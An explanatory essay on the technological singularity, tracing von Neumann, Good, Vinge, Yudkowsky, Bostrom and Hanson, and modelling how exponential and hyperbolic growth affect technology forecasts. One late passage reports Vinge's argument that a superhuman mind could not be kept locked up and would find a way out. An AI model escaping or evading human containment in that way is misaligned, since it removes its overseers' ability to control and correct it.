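# The technological singularity and the limits of technology forecasting

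## What is the technological singularity, and what does it say about prediction?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future transition in which technical progress becomes so fast or so strange that human affairs as we know them end. Most writers on the subject expect the cause to be a superintelligence, an artificial or enhanced mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Some also claim that people before the transition cannot foresee what comes after it, and so cannot tell which technologies will grow explosively.

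The term "singularity" entered discussions of technology's future through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in the form we know. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence and did not record which of them chose the word.

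The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism for the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* reprints the passage in which Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

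Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who began speaking about the singularity in the 1980s, added the claim about forecasting. He argued that people cannot see past the arrival of minds smarter than their own. In his 1993 essay, available as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he wrote that he would be surprised if such minds arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He had earlier compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) explains the comparison by the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole that light from inside cannot cross to reach an outside observer. Eden traces the term itself to black holes, which fits Vinge better than von Neumann, because "essential singularity" was already a textbook term in mathematics for a point near which a function behaves wildly.

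### One word, several claims

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature:

- accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it
- self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of still better technology
- intelligence explosion: Good's loop, in which smarter systems make themselves smarter
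- emergence of superintelligence: such minds come into existence, at whatever speed
- prediction horizon: rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict from present knowledge
- phase transition: life shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance when artificial minds succeed humanity
- complexity disaster: growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis breaks the pattern
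- inflexion point: progress follows an S-curve, which starts out looking exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, and the singularity is the moment when acceleration gives way to slowing
- infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity at a finite date, which few if any people believe

Sandberg sorts the main uses into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The remaining uses can differ widely from these. One defines the singularity as the inflexion point, when progress starts to slow down. D. J. LePoire, whom Sandberg cites, fitted S-curves to the history of physics and got a midpoint of 1925, which would put the singularity in physics about a century ago. People still use the word loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity",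 but he described one long exponential without a decisive tipping point, which is accelerating change without a prediction horizon.

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence, divides thinking about the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claim of the Accelerating Change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the amount of change ahead. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. Vinge's school, the Event Horizon, holds that minds better than ours will make the future far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as smart, so the future after its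 creation is "absolutely unpredictable". The Intelligence Explosion school, where Yudkowsky puts Good and himself, starts from Good's loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, and that this process produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone predicts the computers of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. This forecast contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim because it requires outguessing a superhuman mind. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim because machine designers working at machine speed would not keep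 to the human timetable. So two people can both "believe in the singularity" while one thinks we can predict the dates of inventions and the other thinks we can predict nothing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three claims about the singularity in 1998, in a discussion organised by the economist Robin Hanson. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* explains that Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, thirteen did, and Vinge replied. Bostrom's first claim, Verticality, is that technological development at some point becomes extremely fast. The second, Superintelligence, is that someone creates superhuman minds. The third, Unpredictability, is that past some point we lack knowledge of the future and could not obtain it. Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third failed, there would have been no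 singularity or one whose nature Vinge had mistaken. Vinge answered in part that Verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, as quoted in a later posting, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*.

Each of Bostrom's claims can hold without the others, and Sandberg's survey contains a model for each case.

Superintelligence can arrive without Verticality. Suppose human ability stays at 100 on some scale, while machine ability starts at 20 and gains 2 points a year. Machines draw level after forty years and then pass us, though their rate of progress never increases. Sandberg calls this a linear takeover. He adds that people notice differences between minds near their own level much more than differences far below it, so steady progress could still look sudden.

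In theory, a growth curve can become vertical without superhuman minds. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, a larger population contains more inventors, their inventions allow a still larger population, and the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of people. Several researchers found that world population fitted a curve of this type well until about 1970, when it fell below the curve.

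Unpredictability can arise even in an ordinary market. The researcher Hamacher modelled producers who decide how much to produce in response to a price; that quantity sets the next price, and the cycle repeats. For some supply and demand curves the sequence is chaotic, and a small error about the starting state grows exponentially. This creates a prediction horizon, a point in the future beyond which forecasts do no better than guessing. Hamacher found such horizons more often when he changed the model to imitate one product replacing another.

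Eden prefers a definition of the singularity that combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and he attributes the loss of foresight to the discontinuity. He also reports the criticism of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence but sees no reason to think this step more important than earlier leaps in the complexity of the universe. In Chaisson's view, very fast progress and superhuman minds could both come without any discontinuity in history.

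### Exponential, superexponential, explosive

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period, so the doubling time stays the same. Bostrom (1997) gives two examples in *Predictions from Philosophy?*: scientific knowledge, which had doubled every 10 to 20 years since the Second World War, and processor speed, which was doubling about every 18 months. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises, so doubling times shorten. In explosive growth, a technology's performance or use grows far faster than before, for long enough to multiply many times over.

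Three invented indexes, all starting at 100, show the difference. The exponential index doubles every ten years. The superexponential index takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, and so on. The explosive index rises by 1 percent a year for ten years, then doubles every year.

| Year | Exponential | Superexponential | Explosive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
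| 10 | 200 | 200 | 110 |
| 15 | 283 | 400 | about 3,500 |
| 17.5 | 336 | 800 | about 20,000 |
| 20 | 400 | no value | about 113,000 |

The superexponential index has no value in year 20 because its doublings crowd together. Ten years plus five plus two and a half, continued without end, add up to twenty, so the index passes every finite number before that date. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity, and since no real quantity becomes infinite, its presence means that the equation must fail some time earlier. Sandberg gives the general rule for a stock of knowledge X that grows according to

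X′ = gX^φ

where X′ is the rate of increase and g is a positive constant. With φ equal to 1 the growth is exponential. With any φ above 1 the equation reaches infinity at a finite date; the superexponential index in the table is the case φ = 2, and so is Kremer's population. Shortening doubling times do not always end this way, though. If they run ten years, five, three and a third, two and a half (ten divided by one, two, three, four), their sum has no limit, and the index stays finite forever.

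Sandberg does not think an infinity discredits a model. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain infinities, which physicists take to mark where the theories stop applying. A growth model that reaches infinity at some date may fit the past and present well but still be useless near that date, where factors the modeller left out become dominant.

The explosive index is the hard one to forecast. From year ten it is a plain exponential and easy to extend, but a forecaster in year nine with every figure to date would have seen only 1 percent growth a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that AI will probably cause a similar acceleration, compressing a century of technological progress, at the last century's pace, into ten years. The rate would rise tenfold, and the rise could begin before this decade ends.

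### Fading foresight or an opaque wall

The claim that the singularity defeats prediction has a gradual version and a wall version. In the gradual version, predicting which technologies will take off is hard for the next decade and much harder for the next century, but there is no particular date when foresight is lost. In the wall version, nothing can be known past a certain point. The image comes from Vinge's phrase "an opaque wall across the future".

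Several contributors to the 1998 discussion stated the gradual version explicitly. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer with a book on the subject, took Vinge to mean "just a barrier to confident anticipation of future technologies", which leaves room for less confident anticipation. Alexander Chislenko proposed replacing "singularity" with "Concept Horizon", because a horizon implies an observer. It recedes as the observer moves, and different people meet it at different points. He thought most people had already met it. Hanson saw no sharp horizon, only a view that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", which makes fading the normal condition of all forecasting. He conceded only that new kinds of minds might thicken the fog somewhat.

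*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives a reason why forecasts gradually become less reliable. The work needed to simulate the world exactly grows exponentially, so any forecaster must rely on simplified models, and the errors in those models accumulate until they swamp the forecast. Greater intelligence does little to extend this limit. Vinge, by contrast, argues that prediction fails because the observer is less intelligent than the thing observed.

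Few writers consistently defend the idea of a wall beyond which prediction is impossible. Yudkowsky describes it as the strong claim of a school he does not belong to. Vinge did write that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the creation of smarter machines. Yet in *Singularity*, his reply to thirteen commenters, Vinge (1998) summarized his point in two sentences: superhuman intelligence looks like a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is a weaker claim than "unknowable", although "qualitatively" still suggests a difference in kind. In the copy that Hanson (1998) posted as *Singularity*, Vinge added that he liked speculating about the post-human environment. Hanson had already pointed out that someone who enjoys such speculation can hardly believe in the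 wall, and had asked him to drop the "unknowable" phrase.

An older idea fits neither version. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* notes that the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points", such as a rock balanced on a mountainside, where an imperceptible nudge determines which of two valleys it will fall into. Even an observer who can see both valleys clearly can't predict which one it will be.

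Forecasts of technology can go wrong in a similar way, and they can also go wrong about how far a technology will go or when it will arrive. Good made an error of timing when he judged an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. Forecasters misjudge how far a technology will go when they misjudge the ceiling of its S-curve. They can also misjudge which technology will take off, and Chislenko gave a short history of such errors. People first watched the population explosion, then energy use, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed, and each time they focused on the quantity that was about to peak. Another contributor to the same discussion showed how one error can cause another. If chips with molecule-sized parts, expected around 2020, arrive in 2030, computing may already have gone in another direction, toward large arrays of ordinary processors.

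The argument from explosive growth depends on this last kind of error. Someone who knows which technology to watch can at least fit a curve to it and argue about the date and the upper limit. Bostrom opened his 1997 essay with the lines from *Macbeth* in which Banquo challenges the witches to tell him, if they can see the future, "which grain will grow and which will not".

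## Why did Vernor Vinge think we could not see past minds smarter than ours?

Vinge thought that forecasting technology means forecasting what inventors will do, and that one day the inventors will be minds whose thinking we cannot follow. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. Looking back in 2001, he explained that "the creative impetus would not be from us", so the outcome would be in some sense unknowable. He developed the idea in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in 1983, an essay for a NASA symposium in 1993, an interview in *Wired* in 1995 and a conference talk in 2005.

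### The centre of a black hole

In *Omni*, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

Eden explains the comparison using the event horizon, the edge of a black hole, where the laws of science still hold but we cannot see past it. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking on the black hole's centre, where the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would both break down.

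In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge described a singularity as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. In his conference talk, Vinge (2005) spoke of a place where the rules profoundly change and added that nothing need become infinite. But in a 2008 interview that Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), Vinge favored the image of an event horizon, which blocks an observer's view, more strongly than most people did. The difference matters because someone may be able to replace a failed model with a better one, but no model helps an observer whose view is blocked. Vinge's argument depends on the event horizon image because he placed the problem in the forecaster's own mind.

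### The argument in order

Vinge spread the argument over several texts. Put in order, it runs:

1. If technical progress continues, it will produce minds smarter than any human.
2. A mind that can test ideas by simulating the world internally solves problems much faster than trial and error does, and new minds will run such simulations much faster than ours.
3. Once such minds drive progress, it speeds up, and the minds themselves are among the things they can improve.
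4. To forecast events, a person has to model the minds that drive them.
5. No mind can model a mind far above its own.
6. So nobody today can forecast what happens after such minds take over the work of invention.

Vinge argued explicitly for the first three steps. He left the fourth and fifth mostly implicit and supported them with comparisons between people and animals.

In *Technological Singularity*, a lightly revised version of the NASA essay, Vinge (1993) lists four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers may build superhumanly intelligent computers. Large computer networks and their users may together "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent mind. Interfaces may tie people so closely to computers that the users count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists may improve the human intellect directly. Having several routes made Vinge more confident that superhuman intelligence would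 arrive. He also expected competition to keep the routes open, because if one government banned an advance in automation, someone else would make it.

The routes are not independent, though, because the first three all need better computer hardware. Specialists disagreed widely about how much better it had to be. At a Thinking Machines Corporation workshop in August 1992, most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten billion times too weak. Vinge accepted that if this minority was right, the singularity might never come.

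The second step in Vinge's argument is about simulation. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection. A species becomes better at hunting as its worse hunters leave fewer young, so in Vinge's phrase "the world acts as its own simulator". People can ask "what if?" in their heads and reject a bad plan without trying it, which Vinge thought lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. He argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals. In the 2008 interview he added that Stone Age hunters must already have seemed unnaturally quick and adaptable to the animals around them.

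Faster thinking does not necessarily bring equally faster progress. In a mailing-list exchange among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of human brains, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney replied that computers might begin to matter only above some threshold, and that their total power could exceed that of all human brains within a few decades. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument and still got a doubling time of perhaps two years, which he doubted was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Some problems also can't be solved by simulation alone, because a chemist who lacks a measurement has to take it. The third step is therefore weaker than the comparison with natural selection suggests.

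If we cannot follow a smarter mind, we cannot follow it at any speed, so the conclusion can hold without assuming that the mind is fast. Vinge himself distinguished speed from depth. He called a mind like ours on a faster clock "weak superhumanity". If such a mind ran a million times faster than its keepers, it would have about 2,700 years to think in each of their days. "Strong superhumanity" would be more than added speed. Vinge's example was that even if a dog's mind ran at very high speed, a thousand years of dog life would probably never add up to a human insight.

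The simulation argument supports only the weak kind. A fast human-like mind would reach conclusions before we could, but we could in principle follow its reasoning afterwards, as a student works through a proof that took someone else a lifetime. The fifth step requires the strong kind, so the claim of unknowability depends entirely on whether minds can differ in depth as people differ from dogs.

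### Why science-fiction writers noticed first

Vinge's first evidence came from writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in specific stories what technology may do for us. A writer who wants cities on Mars has to decide when they exist and then work out what else exists by then. If computers keep improving in the meantime, there may also be minds that neither the writer nor the reader can understand, and a human captain flying a spaceship would no longer make sense.

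Science fiction writers had once placed minds smarter than ours millions of years in the future, but careful extrapolation brought them nearer. Vinge wrote in 1993 that galactic empires had once seemed the domain of posthuman beings, and that now even interplanetary empires did. He described this limit on what writers could foresee as an opaque wall. Ten years earlier, in *Omni*, he had put the limit at about a century and said that a story set later than that needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

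Vinge had met this problem when writing fiction. The hero of his 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" is a chimpanzee whose intelligence experimenters have raised to a human level. When Vinge tried to sell a story about a human with superhuman intelligence, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

By the 1993 symposium, this thinking had moved far from ordinary long-range planning. The organisers wanted to encourage ideas for exploring and developing space over the next thousand years, according to NASA's *Vision 21* (1993). In *The Singularity* (1993), the original text of his talk there, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after.

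The writers' trouble is evidence that one technology can spoil forecasts about all the others. It is weaker evidence that the future is unknowable, because a story needs characters whose choices make sense to readers and a forecast doesn't. An economist might correctly predict that a country's output will double without being able to write a convincing scene set there.

Vinge also noticed a change in his own work as a science fiction writer. In the mid-1960s he had easily found ideas that would take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the lead time seemed closer to eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older, though he saw the same effect in others.

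### The goldfish

Vinge's best-known comparison for the claim that minds can differ in depth is the goldfish. In the 2008 interview, he told Orban that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon. In September 1998, he had already estimated that the coming change would very likely be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, "or a goldfish", and a human. In Reason magazine, he said events after the singularity were as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

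The goldfish comparison is meant to exclude ordinary surprise at new technology. An engineer from 1800 would find a mobile phone astonishing, but she could come to understand it if someone taught her about radio and electronics. No teacher could help the goldfish, because it lacks the capacity to use the information. Vinge made this point when he objected to Chislenko's preferred term, "horizon", which suggested to him the technical changes of the past, which the human mind had been flexible enough to absorb.

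In his 2005 talk, Vinge compared the singularity with fire, agriculture and the printing press, but said the closest parallel was perhaps the rise of humans within the animal kingdom. The three inventions changed how people lived, but the same species went on to make the next one.

If the comparison holds, we might fail to recognise superhuman activity when we see it. In Kelly's *Wired* interview, *Singular Visionary* (1995), Vinge applied this idea to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other intelligent life. He suggested that other civilisations may have become so strange that we have no way to interact with them. By 1998, however, he thought that civilisations destroying themselves would explain the silence better.

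The animals in these comparisons also differ in how well they can anticipate people. A chimpanzee living among people learns to anticipate some of what they do, while a flatworm presumably anticipates almost nothing. Vinge gave no way to measure how far above us a mind must be before it becomes opaque, or to tell which animal's position we would be in. Hanson doubted that we would be in any animal's position, since a mind capable of human-level thought might understand higher minds at least in outline. Vinge answered that he had an intuition against this but no "killer argument".

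### What happens to today's reasons for backing a technology

Vinge was willing to say which technology mattered most up to the arrival of superintelligence. In the 2005 talk, he supposed that computing would keep improving exponentially for a few more decades and asked what its "killer app" would be, the use that makes a technology indispensable. His answer was creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans. He had already defended his focus on computing against Chislenko, who thought that people always fix on whichever quantity is about to peak. Vinge agreed that they do, but replied that there was still an objective reason to focus on computer hardware, because powerful computing plausibly leads to superhuman minds and other growth curves don't.

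If Vinge's argument is right, forecasters lose their grounds for choosing between technologies once a superintelligence arrives. Suppose an investor today compares two kinds of battery. She looks at the existing factories, the number of engineers trained in each method, the price of the materials and what drivers want from a car. Nearly all of these are facts about human skills, investments and wants. A superintelligence that sets the research agenda could design a third battery without the trained engineers, or have aims that don't require cars. Even if the investor ranked the two batteries correctly on today's evidence, she wouldn't know which technology will grow explosively.

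Vinge applied this reasoning to the common argument that a technology will stall because it isn't profitable. During the slide into a singularity, he wrote, anyone making this argument would have to consider "just who (or what) is getting the economic return". He also expected that, even before then, existing equipment would no longer hold back new systems. The new systems would be so superior and so easy to install that owners would have to adopt them, however much they had invested in the old ones.

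In 1994 an anonymous writer in the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* made fun of people who had caught Vinge's idea like an illness and talked excitedly about how pointless it was to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics and genetic engineering. Those people had the timing wrong. Vinge's argument gives no reason to distrust forecasts about microelectronics for the years before superintelligence arrives, and Vinge expected better microelectronics to play a large part in creating it. The argument also doesn't undermine any part of a forecast that rests on physics, such as the amount of energy in a given fuel, because that stays the same no matter who is making the decisions.

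### A wall whose date nobody knows

This argument supports the wall version of the claim about prediction. A forecast's reliability depends on whether superhuman minds have arrived by the date in question, not on how far off that date is. A forecast for a century ahead could be quite good if they never came, but one for the year after their arrival would be hopeless. Vinge believed something close to this. He thought that without superhuman intelligence, progress would run along narrow paths and level off within a few hundred years, which would make the future easier to foresee. He set some of his fiction in such a world, whose people remember our time as the "era of failed dreams".

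Even if there is a wall beyond which forecasts fail, a forecaster's confidence can fall gradually with distance, because nobody knows where the wall is. Suppose that in 1993 someone had spread the chances evenly over Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030. A forecast for 2004 would have had no chance of lying beyond the wall, one for 2010 a 20 percent chance, and one for 2020 a 60 percent chance. A gradual loss of confidence therefore can't show whether the limit on forecasting is sharp or gradual.

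The limit on foresight would be less sharp if the transition were slow. Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, which might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, from a soft one, which would take years and leave people arguing about when it began and ended. In a soft takeoff, people might improve their own minds along the way. The roboticist Hans Moravec raised this possibility with Vinge in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he intended to "ride that curve" and expected to find the whole change perfectly clear. Vinge later conceded that our present inability to understand may be moot if we become smarter ourselves. It still matters for forecasting, because Moravec could not describe the new world in 1982 even if he could expect to understand it once he got there.

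Acceleration is secondary in Vinge's argument. He thought von Neumann had imagined something different, ordinary human progress becoming so advanced and so fast that nobody could keep up. Vinge doubted that this would happen without superhuman minds, and wrote in 1993 that without them we would get a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He agreed with Bostrom that even nanotechnology, the precise building of things from molecules, would not produce a singularity unaided, because tools and design problems would become so complex that progress levelled off. But the limit Vinge saw on our foresight does not depend on acceleration. In Sandberg's linear takeover, machines surpass us without ever speeding up, and we would be as unable to see past them as we would after an intelligence explosion.

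### Vinge on the far side of the wall

Vinge never settled how unknowable the world would be after superhuman minds appeared. In 1998 he retreated from "completely unknowable", his phrase to *Wired*, to a mild form of the claim, but said his intuition favoured the strong form. Still, he had come to find a tamer picture more plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with vast unconscious machinery beneath it supplying extraordinarily good "intuition". He found such a mind fairly easy to imagine, since most of what happens in our own heads is unconscious too. In 2005 he called the world after the transition "intrinsically less knowable", which is the mild form, but in 2008 he returned to the strong form with his goldfish comparison.

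Throughout these years, Vinge kept speculating about what lies beyond the singularity. He told the mailing list in 1998 that he usually did so after admitting that he "shouldn't have any business doing so". Elsewhere he argued that if the takeoff is soft, thinking about superhuman minds in advance is "a matter of life and death", because what people do during the transition will affect how it turns out. That argument makes sense only if some of the speculation has a chance of being right.

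In his 1993 essay, Vinge made several predictions about superhuman minds. He expected them to communicate at widely varying speeds and to copy and merge parts of themselves, and he expected a posthuman world to still have uses for machines of about human ability. He also argued that nobody could keep such a mind locked up, since over years of its own time it would find a way out, and that rules strict enough to hold it would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals. If he was justified in making these claims, the fifth step of his argument is too strong, because we may have good reason to expect that a superhuman mind would escape even if we can't work out how.

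## Does faster growth make forecasts worse the farther ahead they reach?

Fast growth alone does not make the distant future harder to forecast. Forecasts get worse with distance when the growth rate changes in ways the forecaster cannot foresee. Vinge attributed the limit on foresight to the superhuman minds that would do the inventing. Even without such minds, it seems that errors should compound as progress does, so that a forecast for 2100 must be far worse than one for 2035. Whether that is right depends on the kind of growth and on what the forecaster wants to know.

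### One small error on two curves

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows exponentially at 2 percent a year, and a forecaster sets the rate 5 percent too high, at 2.1 percent. After t years the true level is e^(0.02t), where e is about 2.718, and the forecast is e^(0.021t). The forecast is therefore too high by a factor of e^(0.001t). After 47 years this factor is 1.048, an error of about 5 percent.

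Now let the growth feed on itself, so that the rate of increase is proportional to the square of the level:

dx/dt = kx²

With x = 1 at the start and k = 0.02, this quantity also begins by growing 2 percent a year. Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x = 1 − kt, and so

x = 1/(1 − kt)

This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity in year 50. A forecaster who again sets the constant 5 percent too high, at 0.021, would expect it to reach infinity in the middle of year 48.

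| Year | Exponential level | Forecast too high by | Hyperbolic level | Forecast too high by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1.49 | 2% | 1.67 | 3% |
| 40 | 2.23 | 4% | 5.00 | 25% |
| 47 | 2.56 | 5% | 16.7 | a factor of 4.6 |

For a small error in the constant, the percentage error in the exponential forecast is kt times the percentage error in the constant, so it grows linearly with time. In the hyperbolic forecast, the multiplier is kt/(1 − kt), which grows without limit as year 50 approaches. Setting the constant too high also causes a much larger error in the hyperbolic forecast than setting it too low by the same amount. If the forecaster had set it 5 percent too low, the forecast for year 47 would have been 44 percent too low.

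The two forecasters do equally well if they predict dates instead of levels. The constant only determines how quickly the quantity passes through its levels, so a forecaster who overestimates it by 5 percent expects each level about 5 percent too early. The exponential quantity reaches 10 in year 115, when its forecaster expected year 110, and the hyperbolic quantity reaches 10 in year 45, when its forecaster expected year 43. But by then the hyperbolic quantity needs only two and a half years to double again, so even a small error in the date produces a large error in the predicted level.

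Faster exponential growth makes forecast errors appear sooner. At 10 percent a year, the same 5 percent mistake about the rate makes the forecast 5 percent too high after nine years and 26 percent too high after 47. In both cases, though, the error reaches 5 percent when the quantity has grown to about two and a half times its starting size. With exponential growth, the error depends on how much the quantity has grown, however many years that took.

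### Naming the faster of two technologies

Someone choosing between technologies needs to know only which will be ahead, not how far each will go. Suppose two technologies start at the same level, and the first grows faster by an average of 0.10 a year in natural logarithms, or roughly 10 percent a year. Let D be the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first technology's level to the second's. D starts at zero, and the first technology leads whenever D is positive. Any growth the two share cancels out of D. Predicting which will lead is therefore the same problem for two technologies with yearly log growth of 0.12 and 0.02 as for two with 1.12 and 1.02, though the second pair grows much faster.

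In the first case, growth rates are fixed and known, but there are random good and bad years. The shocks to D have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 0.30 in the first year. Because independent shocks partly cancel, their combined spread grows only with the square root of time, reaching 0.30√t after t years. The average lead grows in proportion to time, reaching 0.10t. Dividing the lead by the spread gives √t/3, the number of standard deviations by which the average lead exceeds zero. If the shocks follow a bell curve, the chance of naming the leader correctly is 63 percent at one year and 97 percent at thirty. The forecast becomes more reliable the farther ahead it reaches, just as the better chess player is more likely to win a long match than a single game.

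Now suppose there are no shocks, but the forecaster doesn't know the rates exactly. The gap is fixed, and the forecaster's best guess of it is 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.10. D equals the gap multiplied by t, so its sign depends only on the sign of the gap. The forecaster therefore has an 84 percent chance of naming the leader, whether the forecast is for next year or a century from now.

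The odds fall with distance only if the gap changes at random over time. Suppose it starts at a known 0.10 and then drifts at random, with a standard deviation of 0.05√t after t years. A change in the gap at time s affects D for the remaining t − s years, so it adds 0.05²(t − s)² to the variance of D. Summing these contributions from the start to year t gives a variance of 0.05²t³/3, and so a standard deviation of 0.05√(t³/3). This grows faster than the average lead, so the lead divided by the standard deviation, about 3.46/√t, shrinks as t grows.

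The last column of the table combines the shocks, the uncertain starting gap and the drift.

| Years ahead | Random shocks only | Uncertain but fixed gap | Wandering gap | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63% | 84% | nearly 100% | 62% |
| 10 | 85% | 84% | 86% | 73% |
| 30 | 97% | 84% | 74% | 70% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 84% | 64% | 63% |

With all three at work, the forecaster does best at about ten years. Noise spoils the short forecast and drift spoils the long one.

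Explosive growth can therefore hide which technology will win only if the technologies' growth rates change relative to one another. Even then, the chance of predicting the winner falls gradually toward 50 percent without reaching it, and is still 55 percent after about 760 years. These figures depend on an invented drift of 0.05 in the gap between growth rates, and only the record of past forecasts can show how much real gaps drift. The calculation also assumes two known contenders, which leaves out the harder case of a technology nobody has thought of yet.

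Speeding up the whole of history would change how soon the odds shift, but not which column describes the world. If technology went through a century of progress in a decade, as Forethought expects, the odds in the wandering column would fall to 74 percent after three years instead of thirty, and the odds in the shocks column would reach 97 percent just as early.

### When the growth rate rises with size

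In Sandberg's equation X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, the growth rate X′/X equals gX^(φ−1). Growth is superexponential when φ is above 1, because the growth rate then rises with X, and doubling the stock of knowledge more than doubles the pace at which new knowledge arrives. Knowledge still grows when φ is below 1, but its growth rate falls.

If X starts at 1 and φ is above 1, the equation reaches infinity after 1/((φ − 1)g) years. With g at 0.02 that is 50 years for φ = 2, 100 years for φ = 1.5 and 500 years for φ = 1.1. A forecaster who knew φ would know roughly what to expect, but early data hardly reveal it:

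| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 | φ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 47 | 2.16 | 2.56 | 3.56 | 16.7 |
| 60 | 2.56 | 3.32 | 6.25 | no value |

After ten years, the highest curve is about 3 percent above the lowest, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide. Fifty years later, one of the four has already reached infinity, while another has little more than doubled. An error in φ therefore distorts the forecast far more than a 5 percent error in g.

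A small change to a growth equation can determine whether growth stays finite or becomes infinite. Sandberg describes equations that the roboticist Moravec tried out after reading Vinge. If X′ = (1 + log X)X, growth is faster than exponential but X never reaches infinity. If the logarithm is squared, X reaches infinity at a definite date. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil found it hard to justify any theory in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its size raised to a power above 1. He preferred the equation with the unsquared logarithm.

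Several weak feedback loops can together have the same effect as a strong one. Sandberg reports a model in which research uses both capital and past inventions. In that model, growth can become explosive even with a fixed population, and even when neither capital nor past inventions could cause it alone. Examining each loop separately therefore can't rule out φ above 1.

### Do ideas get harder to find?

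Hanson objected in 1998 that people work on the easiest improvements first. Students learn the most valuable concepts early, so the value of further schooling falls. Factory workers get better at a task, but more and more slowly. For decades computers had made engineers more productive without accelerating Moore's law, because the design problems got harder as the engineers got better at them. Hanson also argued that faster or smarter thinking lowers the cost of some kinds of production once, which makes world output jump but doesn't by itself raise the growth rate afterwards.

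In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad supports the objection with figures. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and Moore's law continued only because companies added more people and money. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A cleverer angler still has to catch the harder fish that remain, so handing research to machines doesn't remove the difficulty.

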